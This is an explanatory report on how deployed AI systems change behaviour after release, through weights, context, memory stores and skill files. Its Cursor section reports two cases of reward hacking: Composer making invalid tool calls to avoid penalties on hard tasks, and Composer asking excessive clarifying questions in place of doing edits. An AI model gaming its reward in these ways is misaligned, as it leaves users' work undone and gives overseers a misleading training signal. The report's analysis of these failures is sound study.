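# How deployed AI systems learn, reuse stored skills and unlearn

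## Which parts of a deployed AI system can change its behaviour?

A deployed AI system is one that its developer has released for use, such as a chatbot or a program that handles a shop's customer service. Its behaviour can change after release. Sometimes the developer has trained the underlying model further. In other cases the model stays the same, but the system now reads something it did not read before, such as a saved note about the user or a document pasted into the conversation. A user may see no difference between these changes, but they vary in how long they last, how many people they affect and what it takes to undo them.

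Most of the evidence concerns systems built on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that classical research on how such networks keep learning assumed that learning happens in a training phase before release, that the network's internal numbers store whatever it has learned, and that one particular kind of mathematical update puts it there. While in use, current systems also accumulate text, code and records outside the network.

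### Weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. For a language model the training material is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula called the loss turns the result into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that really did come next:

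*L* = −ln *p*

A network that gave the right token a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.61 on that token. At 0.25 the loss would be about 1.39. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope measures how much *L* would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

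Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over enormous amounts of text, then usually train the model further on examples or ratings of good answers. Each step changes a great many weights, and later steps change the same weights again. As a result, no single weight holds a fact such as a shop's refund period, and nobody can find that fact by looking through the weights.

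Training normally stops at release, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job changes none of its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, explains. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called frozen. The developer can still replace it with an updated version or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A cheaper kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. The most popular kind of adapter, LoRA, needs about as much memory as one short phone video, according to the article. Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform adjust its Gemini models this way, so people outside the company that built a model can also change its behaviour through weights.

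### Context, and why a frozen model starts afresh

The weights are the same for every conversation, but the context differs. The context is the text and other input that the model reads when it produces an answer. It usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and any documents the system has fetched. The context affects the answer without changing the weights. For example, a model will often do a task better after reading a few worked examples of it, which researchers call in-context learning.

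A frozen model keeps nothing after it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs call the company's model, Claude, as stateless by default. The program must therefore send the whole conversation again with every request. When a user writes a tenth message, the model processes the first nine again, along with its replies. Anthropic also lets programmers write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so the model can continue from answers it never gave. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request to its models as independent and stateless. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers so that the program does not have to resend it, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

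So a new conversation begins with no trace of the last one unless something puts a trace back into the context. Chatbots that appear to remember their users depend on this. According to an article in Transformer, Claude's "memory" is a separate database that the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file. The article compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

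A system cannot keep putting everything back into the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, because the window has a hard limit, now one to two million tokens for several models. Hou and colleagues add that models use very long contexts unevenly, so a passage inside the window can still have little effect. Some part of the system therefore has to select what to put back.

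### What an agent adds to a model

An agent is a model together with memory, tools and a program that runs the model and largely decides what enters its context. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to look up an order. The program carries out the request and places the result in the context, and the model continues from there. Hou and colleagues use "harness" for everything around the model that builders can edit without changing its weights. They divide the harness into memory, skills and protocols (system prompts, rule files and message formats).

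Persistent memory consists of records that are kept outside the model between sessions and return to the context when they seem relevant. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how this works in one current product. Each session starts with a fresh context by default, but a developer can attach a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's working environment. The system adds a short note to the system prompt with the folder's location and purpose. The agent opens the files with its ordinary file tools, and their contents enter the context as tool results. Unless the developer has made the store read-only, the agent can also save files there, which it can read in later sessions with the same store attached.

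The weights do not change at any point in this cycle. A stored file affects behaviour only once something loads it into the context. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that edits to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the company's coding agent, do not apply in the middle of a session.

### The stores

A store is any part of a system that can hold a change in behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the test of an agent's memory is whether its later actions improve. This report uses the paper's four "substrates", or places where experience can persist. Contextual memory is the text currently in the model's input. Activation memory consists of internal states that the network computed while reading. External addressable memory consists of records outside the model that the system can look up and change one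 at a time. Adaptive parametric memory consists of weights and adapters that experience can still change after release.

The paper classifies each state by where it persists, regardless of how it enters the model. A note from a database therefore counts as external memory even when a copy of it is in the prompt. This matters in practice because clearing the conversation removes the copy, but the database can supply the note again the next day.

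Activation memory, the least familiar of these, saves internal states that a model computes as it reads. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Saving them in a "KV cache" avoids processing the same text twice. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes caches that last five minutes, renewed at each use, or one hour for a higher price. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, different organisations had separate caches. This kind of cache cuts cost and should not change behaviour, because the system uses it only when a new request begins with the same text. Some research systems also maintain a pool of internal states that the model reads and rewrites as it works, so lasting changes in behaviour can build up.

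Researchers disagree about how to classify such systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classes MemoryLLM, which attaches a writable pool of this kind to a fixed network, as activation memory. Hou and colleagues treat it as part of the model's parameters, and they group key-value caches with external memory. Under either classification, the practical difficulty is that nobody can open a saved internal state and correct one line of it.

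| Store | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | Whom it affects | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The developer; customers, where the developer offers fine-tuning | Until someone updates or replaces them | Everyone whose requests run on those weights; for an adapter, only those whose requests use it | No. They are numbers, with no separate entry for each fact |
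| Context | The developer, the user, and anyone whose text a search or tool brings in | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the window | One conversation; all users if the developer edits the shared system prompt | Yes, though users may not see all of it |
| Saved internal states | The software that runs the model, from what the model has read | Minutes to an hour in a commercial cache; longer in some research systems | Whoever's requests reuse the saved state | Hardly. They are numbers that make sense only to one model |
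| Memory records and skill files | The agent, the developer, sometimes the user | Until someone edits or deletes them, or a set period runs out | One user, a team or everyone, depending on who shares the store | Yes, where they are text |
| Tools | Programmers; in some systems the agent | Until someone changes the code or withdraws the tool | Everyone whose agent calls the tool | Yes, for those with access to the code |

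The paper's scheme has no separate substrate for tools and counts code repositories as external memory. Tools have their own row because a tool can change an outcome without adding any instruction to the context. For example, if an agent calls a function to check whether an order still qualifies for a refund, and a programmer edits one number in that function, the agent's decisions change while its weights, instructions and records stay the same. Agents sometimes write such code themselves. Hou and colleagues cite Voyager, an agent that writes code as it explores its environment and saves it in a permanent library for reuse.

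How many people a memory record affects depends on how the builders set up access. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside separate stores for each user that agents can also write to. A mistaken entry affects only one user if it is in that user's store, but everyone if it is in the shared store.

According to Hou and colleagues, as you move from weights to external memory to context, information takes fewer resources to write and is easier to interpret, but the system recalls it less dependably. This is a survey's generalisation, not based on any single measurement, and individual systems will depart from it. It helps explain why builders combine stores and why the same behaviour may be stored in more than one of them.

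### Events, facts and procedures

Records differ in kind as well as location. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates records of events (what happened), facts (what is known) and procedures (how to act). A record's kind depends on how it is used, not how it is worded, so the same sentence can be a fact in one task and an instruction in another. Systems also turn one kind into another. They may derive a general fact from several similar events, or turn a course of action that has worked repeatedly into a stored skill, a written procedure or piece of code that the system saves and later loads for similar tasks. The new record is shorter and easier to reuse, but it often loses its link to the events behind it, and the system can mistake a coincidence in a few early cases for a general rule.

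An invented example illustrates these distinctions here and later in the report. A shop runs a support agent, and the shop's rule allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. For months the agent turns down requests made after the 30 days. Then a customer asks on day 45 and the agent approves the refund, although nobody at the shop has changed the rule.

In version A, the shop has fine-tuned the model on transcripts of old support chats in which human staff often gave refunds after the deadline. The change is in the weights, so someone who read every instruction and file that the agent uses would find the 30-day rule and nothing that contradicts it.

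In version B, a skill file on handling refunds contains a line instructing the agent to approve requests up to day 45. The program loads the file whenever a customer mentions a refund. This procedure is stored in external memory, and the weights are unchanged. An employee who opened the file could spot the line in a minute.

In version C, the weights are again unchanged and no file mentions a 45-day limit. Before it answers, the agent searches a database of past cases and finds several in which staff approved late refunds. With those cases in its context, the model follows their example. Each approval may have been a reasonable exception at the time, but the database holds only events, and the rule that the agent now seems to apply is not written down anywhere.

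The customer on day 45 gets the same polite approval in all three versions.

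## How does a system learn by changing its weights after release?

In version A of the refund example, the shop fine-tuned its model once, on a file of old transcripts. Some companies repeat this kind of training every week, every night or every few hours, on data collected as people use the system.

### One update from start to finish

If the shop wants to update its model regularly from live conversations, the program that runs the agent first has to log each conversation, the model version used, and what happened afterwards.

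The shop then turns the logs into a training signal. If an employee has rewritten a bad reply, the shop can use the new text as a target, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If there is no corrected text, the shop can score what the model did with a number called a reward. But a reward for satisfied customers would gradually teach the model to approve late refunds, because customers who get their money back tend to be satisfied. This would happen even though nobody had decided to change the 30-day rule.

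Next, the training software computes a gradient for each logged example and averages over a batch of *n* examples:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (1/*n*) × Σ ∂*L*ᵢ/∂*w*

Because of the averaging, one odd conversation in a large batch hardly changes the weights, but hundreds that push them in the same direction change them a lot. After one or more of these steps, the shop has a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Before sending customers to the new version, the shop should test it on conversations kept out of training, including ordinary cases the old version handled well.

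Replacing the model can be very simple. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system (not a language model) that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware. Every night, LEAP trains on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and holds back the newest day as a test. It saves the new model as a numbered file that can't be changed, then updates a pointer, the address from which the live system loads its model. Each job that LEAP places adds a measured speed to the data, so LEAP's decisions affect what it later trains on.

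### How often, and for whom

LEAP is an example of periodic retraining, in which a company gathers data for a while and then trains a new version. Every week, Bosch retrains a system that recognises faults in anti-lock brakes at its Immenstadt site. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that models predicting the quality of semiconductor materials quickly lost accuracy without regular retraining in nearly every scenario tested. Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as after every five batches of material, was enough as long as it kept up with changes in the data.

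Online learning from live use follows the same steps in a much shorter loop. Users' reactions to each version provide the data for the next. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop for coding assistants. Users accept or reject suggested code, and the software updates the model based on those choices and sends it back to the assistant. An A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one, then determines whether the new version goes into general use.

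Both approaches normally change one set of weights for everybody. A company could instead train a small adapter for each user, which would keep one customer's habits out of another's answers. Letta, which builds agents with text-based memory and so has an interest in the comparison, argues that adapters make this affordable but leave many problems unsolved. Developers usually train and test adapters offline, and frequent small updates for each user would require an automatic way to choose the learning signal, weigh recent information against old and detect harmful updates. Training shared weights on all users' experience avoids a separate training run for each person but risks leaking one user's private data to another.

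A model's weights can change while it is answering, which is called test-time training. In Google's Titans design, according to Transformer, a small memory module runs next to a larger model and updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the larger model stays frozen. This learning doesn't last if the system discards the changed weights after the answer, because the next conversation then starts from the old ones.

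### Why new training damages old abilities

The gradient for a batch of refund chats contains information about refund chats only. The same weights also help the model to write a polite apology or work out a delivery date, and nothing in the update protects those abilities. A large loss of earlier abilities through such updates is called catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which language models with one to seven billion weights lost reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge as fine-tuning went on. They also cite TRACE, a benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks also weakened the effects of the models' earlier safety training.

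One remedy is to retrain on all the old data together with the new, but for a large language model this is slow and very expensive, and sometimes the old data no longer exist. The methods below try to get most of the benefit with less time and money.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes a sample of old examples into the new training material. In each step, the software draws one batch from the new data and another from a stored buffer, and lowers a combined loss:

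*L* = *L*(new) + λ × *L*(old)

The number λ sets how much the old examples count. Replay is simple and does well in comparisons. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) tested several methods on nine engineering benchmarks, and in its preliminary results replay performed about as well as full retraining. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested a fault detector that relied on replay, with no more specialised protection. In one set of tests, its score on earlier tasks fell by only 0.023, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1. Replay also works at larger scale. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text. They mixed in a small share of the original text and raised the learning rate again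 at the start of the new training.

Replay fails where a company cannot keep the old data, whether because of their volume or because of rules on storage. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposed to recover old examples from the network itself. Their method, ReCL, rests on a theoretical result about certain networks: after enough training, the weights are close to a weighted sum of the network's gradients on its training examples. ReCL therefore starts from random inputs *x*ᵢ and adjusts them, together with the multipliers λᵢ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

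‖ *w* − Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(*w*; *x*ᵢ) ‖²

Here Φ is the network's output and ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The adjusted inputs come to resemble the old training data, and ReCL mixes them with the new data as in ordinary replay. The first tests used small networks and public image datasets.

In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) extended the work to Bosch, where two of the original team worked. They tested ReCL for predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need attention) on an internal dataset from high-volume precision machining, then applied it to streaming machine data. They report large gains throughout. The main factory test used recorded data. It measures how well the method would have coped with a sequence of past changes, but does not show how a plant would fare if it relied on a model that kept changing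 its own weights.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

*L* = *L*(new) + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

In this formula, *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* at the end of the old training, and *F*ᵢ is an estimate of its importance, known as the Fisher information. To estimate it, the software takes the slope of the log probability of old outputs with respect to that weight, squares it and averages over old examples. Suppose λ is 2, one weight has an importance of 4 and another has an importance of 0.1. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 1.0 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.025, so training will mostly change the second weight to fit the new material.

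The drawback is that a weight can be important for the old task and necessary for the new one, so a strong penalty preserves old abilities but slows learning. EWC can also be the wrong method. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) compared it with joint training on three manufacturing batches of the same kind of battery cell, and joint training was strictly better. The batches held overlapping information, so learning one didn't conflict with remembering another. A penalty like EWC's makes more sense when the new data differ from the old, as they would with another cell chemistry.

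### Adding small adapters

A LoRA adapter builds its correction to a table of weights *W* from two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a "rank" of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. A higher rank allows a richer correction but requires training more numbers.

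*Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) tested its method on a series of image tasks. When the LoRA rank was raised from 4 to 32, accuracy after the last task rose from 76.92% to 78.62%. Across ranks from 4 to 64, the method trained between 0.15 million and 2.36 million parameters.

Since *W* stays intact, the shop could restore its old model by switching a refund adapter off. While the adapter is on, however, it can still disturb answers about other matters. In the image study, the adapters were also merged into the main network after training so that they would add no computation during use. When a builder merges adapters repeatedly, each new correction changes the same weights as the last, and interference becomes a problem again. The study's method deals with this by adjusting how strongly it merges each correction, which requires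 storing another 54 megabytes of statistics on the importance of the weights.

### Learning from the model's own predictions

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to possible outputs. In self-distillation, both are versions of the same model. An early method, Learning without Forgetting, uses a copy from before the update as the teacher. The software feeds the new examples to both versions and penalises the new one for drifting away from the old one's outputs:

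*L* = *L*(new) + λ × Σ *p*(old) ln [*p*(old) / *p*(new)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs and is called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two versions agree completely.

A newer form, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same measure to teach a model something new, and can move material from its context into its weights. The teacher is the model with a hint or document in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities at every token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, the model might give "decline" a probability of 0.9 and "approve" 0.1 with the refund rule in its context, but give each 0.5 without it. The divergence is then about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and the model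 has learned most of the rule's effect without having the rule in its context.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning (RL) also has the model produce its own answers, but instead of a teacher's probabilities it uses a reward for each one. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the basic formula, the policy gradient:

∇*J* = average of [ ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

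The policy π is the model, *s* is the situation it faces, *a* is what it does and *R* is the reward. *J* is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. Training makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. The average is correct only if the current model produced the actions. Such data are called on-policy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, because the target texts come from people or other models.

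According to Hou and colleagues, off-policy updates tend to move a model far from its initial behaviour and cause pronounced forgetting, while RL causes notably less. A likely reason is that supervised targets often contain wording that the model would hardly ever produce. If the model gives a target token a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is about 6.9, and training pushes the weights strongly towards producing it, even if the difference is only one of style. RL shifts probability among answers that the model already gives, which usually takes a smaller change.

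This evidence comes from a survey's summary of other researchers' experiments, so it is better support for the direction of the effect than for its size. RL can also weaken a model's other abilities. Hou and colleagues note that this happened when OpenAI's InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and that its developers countered it by mixing gradients from the original training data into the RL updates, which is a kind of replay. RL also cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces. If the shop introduced a new returns address, the model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance, but a supervised example or a teacher with the address in its context could supply it.

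### Cursor

The best-documented case of a language model that learns from live use is the one in Cursor, a program for writing code. The available figures come from the company's own posts.

The company started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none at all. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

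0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

So a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

Because policy gradients need on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can compute the next step. At the time, this took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. On these numbers, the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number rejected would fall from 75 to 54.

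In March 2026 the company described the same approach for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it. Their system collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. The new checkpoint must pass a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, before it goes live. A full cycle takes about five hours.

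In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The post omits the number of users and the margin of error. The gains in quality are modest, but they may accumulate for a company that can ship several checkpoints a day.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one, the training system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so these calls never earned a negative reward, whereas genuine attempts that failed did. Training made the model less likely to attempt hard tasks, and it began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

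In the second case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. The model could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question, and the reward did not penalize it for leaving the work undone. It asked more and more questions, and its rate of editing dropped steeply until the company noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulation does, because real users who want to get something done will not put up with them. Their argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it did not. Live use produced evidence of the second trick, but Cursor's staff had to find it by watching the rate of edits, which was not part of the reward.

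The feedback may also change as agents take on longer jobs. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit. If they return only every few hours, the company will get fewer responses, though each will be about a finished piece of work.

### Do the leading chat models learn this way?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apparently do not update the weights of their chat models this way, but the public evidence is second-hand. Transformer's account of frozen weights is journalism. Letta names Tab as the one notable exception among language models in commercial use, and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months. None of these is a statement by the three companies about their own chat models, and a developer could run a small live experiment without announcing it. Composer has become another exception since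 Letta wrote, and it is a broader system than Tab, which completes short pieces of code.

User feedback on a frozen model can still reach the weights months later through periodic retraining, if the developer includes logged conversations in the training data for its next release. A faster feedback loop seems to be missing, for practical reasons. A programmer who keeps or deletes an edit shows fairly clearly whether it was useful, while a chat about a medical worry or a poem may end without any sign of whether the answer was good. Chat feedback is also easy to abuse. Transformer notes that bad actors could easily teach racism to a model that updated itself after every user comment.

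## How does a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

Cursor can retrain its model every few hours because it has a training system and a constant flow of users. A company without them, such as the shop, can still get better results from a frozen model by changing what the model reads.

### Examples in the context

If the shop places a few old refund cases in front of a new request, the same weights act on different input, so the model gives different probabilities to the possible replies. The cases can show the model which details matter, how to word a reply and what staff usually decide. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, express this as an "effective policy":

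π(effective)(*a* | *q*) = π(frozen)(*a* | *q*, *I*)

Here *q* is the task, *a* is what the agent does and *I* is the context the system has put together for the task. The behaviour on the left-hand side changes whenever *I* changes, even though the model on the right-hand side is fixed.

In practice a search usually picks the examples, so behaviour also depends on what the search finds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, write the chance of an action as a sum over everything in the memory *M*:

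π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ μ(*c* | *s*, *M*) × *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

In this formula, *s* is the situation, μ is the probability that the search returns record *c*, and *p* is the probability that the frozen model takes action *a* after reading *c*. Suppose the search returns an approved late refund 70% of the time and a declined one 30%. If the model approves with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second, the chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If staff then approve more late refunds and the search returns an approved case 90% of the time, the chance rises to 0.82.

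### Making the change last

To keep an improvement beyond one conversation, the system has to save something and find it again later. Version B of the refund example shows how this can happen. Suppose that no employee wrote the line about day 45 in the skill file, and that the agent added it as follows:

1. The agent acts. A customer asks for a refund 45 days after the delivery date in the courier's records, and the agent declines.
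2. Feedback arrives. The customer complains, and an employee discovers that the courier left the parcel at the wrong address for 15 days. The customer has had it for only 30 days, so the employee grants the refund.
3. The agent writes a record. The program shows the model the conversation and the employee's decision and asks for a lesson. The model writes: "WHEN a customer asks for a refund up to 45 days after delivery, THEN approve it."
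4. The program indexes the record. It puts the line in the skill file on refunds, which has a short description that lets the system find it.
5. The program retrieves the record. Another customer asks for a refund on day 45, and the program loads the file.
6. The agent follows it and approves the request, although this parcel arrived at the right address.

The employee applied the 30-day rule correctly, but the model's lesson omitted the courier's mistake. Further feedback may not reveal the problem, because the second customer is happy with the refund and a system that counts satisfied customers would record the faulty lesson as a success.

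The WHEN–THEN form comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). To guard against this sort of error, its instructions require the agent to include in the WHEN part whatever it could observe that distinguishes the situation from similar ones. If two similar situations need different actions, the agent must write a single rule with a branch for each. For the shop, one branch would cover parcels that went to the wrong address and the other ordinary late requests.

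### How Memento-Skills builds its library

Voyager, a code-writing agent from 2023, was an early system with a growing skill library. According to Xu and Wang, it also refined its skills using feedback from running them. Memento-Skills, released in March 2026, applies the same idea to folders that can hold written instructions and prompts as well as code.

The system starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and an empty list of general tips. When a task comes in, a component called the router chooses a skill. If nothing suits the task, the system can write a new skill on the spot. The frozen model then works through the skill's steps, and a judge marks the result right or wrong. Each skill *c* has a utility score, which is its success rate so far:

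*U*(*c*) = successes / (successes + failures)

After a success, the system only updates this score. After a failure, it also saves a tip, and a language model reads the record of the attempt to identify the skill most responsible. If that skill has had enough trials and its utility is below a set threshold, the system designs a replacement or an additional skill. Otherwise it edits the existing files, for instance by adding a warning about the mistake. It then generates a test case for the changed skill and restores the old version if the new one fails. Finally, it can retry the original task up to a fixed number of times.

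The large model's weights never change, but the router is a small neural network. The developers trained it beforehand to choose skills that would work, because a skill can share many words with a request and still be the wrong one. On 140 artificial requests, the trained router ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, against 54% for the same network before this training and 32% for a keyword search. The training raised the rate of finished tasks much less, from 79% to 80%.

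Zhou and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Flash to compare the full system, on two sets of questions, with a reduced version that could retrieve skills and collect feedback but could not rewrite skills or create better ones after a failure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in eight subjects, the full system practised on 788 questions and then answered 38.7% of 342 new ones correctly, compared with 17.9% for the reduced version. By then its library had grown to 235 skills. A skill improved on one biology question was often useful for another.

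On GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions that require web browsing and other tools, the scores were 66.0% and 52.3%, a difference of about nine answers on only 65 test questions. The difference is also hard to explain, because the questions had so little in common that the system never used most of the skills it had improved in practice. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore better evidence that saved skills carry over to new tasks, at least when the tasks fall into familiar groups. Both tests supplied correct answers for the judge to use during practice, which a working shop often can't do.

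### How a product selects and loads a skill

Anthropic's Agent Skills are a commercial example of skill files. Each skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that begins with a name and a description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how skills are loaded, using a skill for PDF documents as an example.

When Claude starts, the program adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. If a user asks for help with a PDF form, Claude compares the request with the descriptions and uses a command-line tool to read the full SKILL.md for PDFs. That file refers to forms.md, which has instructions for filling in forms. Claude opens forms.md only for tasks that involve a form. The skill's folder also contains a script that lists the fields in a PDF form,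 and Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

This arrangement lets a system store far more instructions than would fit in the context window. However, Claude has to decide whether to open a file based on a sentence or two. If the shop described its refund skill as "for customers who are unhappy with an order", Claude might load it for a broken lamp or a late parcel. Anthropic therefore advises skill authors to pay particular attention to the name and description.

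At first, people directed the writing of Agent Skills. Anthropic suggested that users ask Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and said its goal was for agents to eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The company has since published the format as an open standard, so the same skill folder can work in other companies' agents.

### Replaying, adapting and combining skills

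An agent can replay a stored procedure, which means running it without changes. The program that lists form fields, for example, performs the same operations on every PDF. Replay takes little compute and is consistent, but it works only if the new task has the structure the procedure was designed for.

Written skills usually leave more for the model to work out. In MemCryst, Xu and Wang's system, a language model reads several related episodes and writes a general procedure with slots in place of the details. A skill for cleaning an object and putting it away would have slots for the object and its destination. The agent adapts the procedure to a new task by filling the slots with details from that task and from facts it has stored separately.

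In Xu and Wang's tests on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, skills helped a frozen Qwen3-8B model only when its context also included facts about the situation. The model succeeded on 63.17% of tasks with both facts and skills, and on 59.83% with stored memory but no skills. With skills alone it succeeded on 50.50%, about the same as an agent with no stored experience (51.50%).

An agent can also combine several skills in one task. To handle a refund, it might use one skill to find the delivery date, another to check the courier's records and a third to write the reply. The agent may then behave in a way that no single skill file describes. An error in the first skill can lead to a wrong decision about the refund even if the other skills work perfectly.

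### Learning on the job at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent could gain from feedback on its own work. They used the banking tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. In these tasks, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and can change the bank's database. It has to look up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

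The agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The main tests used Mistral Large, a model whose weights a company can download and run itself. In the baseline condition, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next. In the other two conditions, it also had a memory store, which was empty at first. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a lesson. In one of these two conditions, it also received the verified list of correct actions after a failure.

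| What the agent could learn from | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 | Tasks solved among the 84 that the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy search only) | 6.4% | 13 | 0 |
| Whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | 16 | 5 |
| Whether it had succeeded, plus corrections after failures | 17.0% | 32 | 22 |

With corrections, the agent's success rate was 2.6 times the baseline, but it still failed in five attempts out of six. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, raising its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

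Mistral Large solved more tasks with corrections, but less consistently. After solving a task, it solved the same task in the next round 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from success and failure alone. Corrections let it solve tasks it could not have worked out by itself, but it didn't always find or apply the rule correctly the next time.

The improvement came almost entirely from repeating the same tasks. In the first round, the agent with corrections solved 9 of the 97 tasks and the baseline solved 6, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of that round, the store already contained lessons from most of the other tasks, but these gave the agent no clear advantage on new ones. In the fourth round, after receiving corrections on the tasks themselves, the agent solved 23. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task in the benchmark tends to depend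 on a different rule.

Using the store took more than looking up an answer, because the simulated customer behaved somewhat differently each time and the agent had to recognise the situation before it could use a rule. Another model could use the rules too. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% with its own. This is good evidence that one model can use another's notes, but it does not show that the notes help with unfamiliar problems, because the store came from the same 97 tasks.

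Even this limited improvement could be valuable to a business with recurring requests. But the test supplied a perfectly accurate verdict after every conversation, and a real shop would get less reliable feedback. Each condition was also run only once, and the researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

### When agents copy old mistakes

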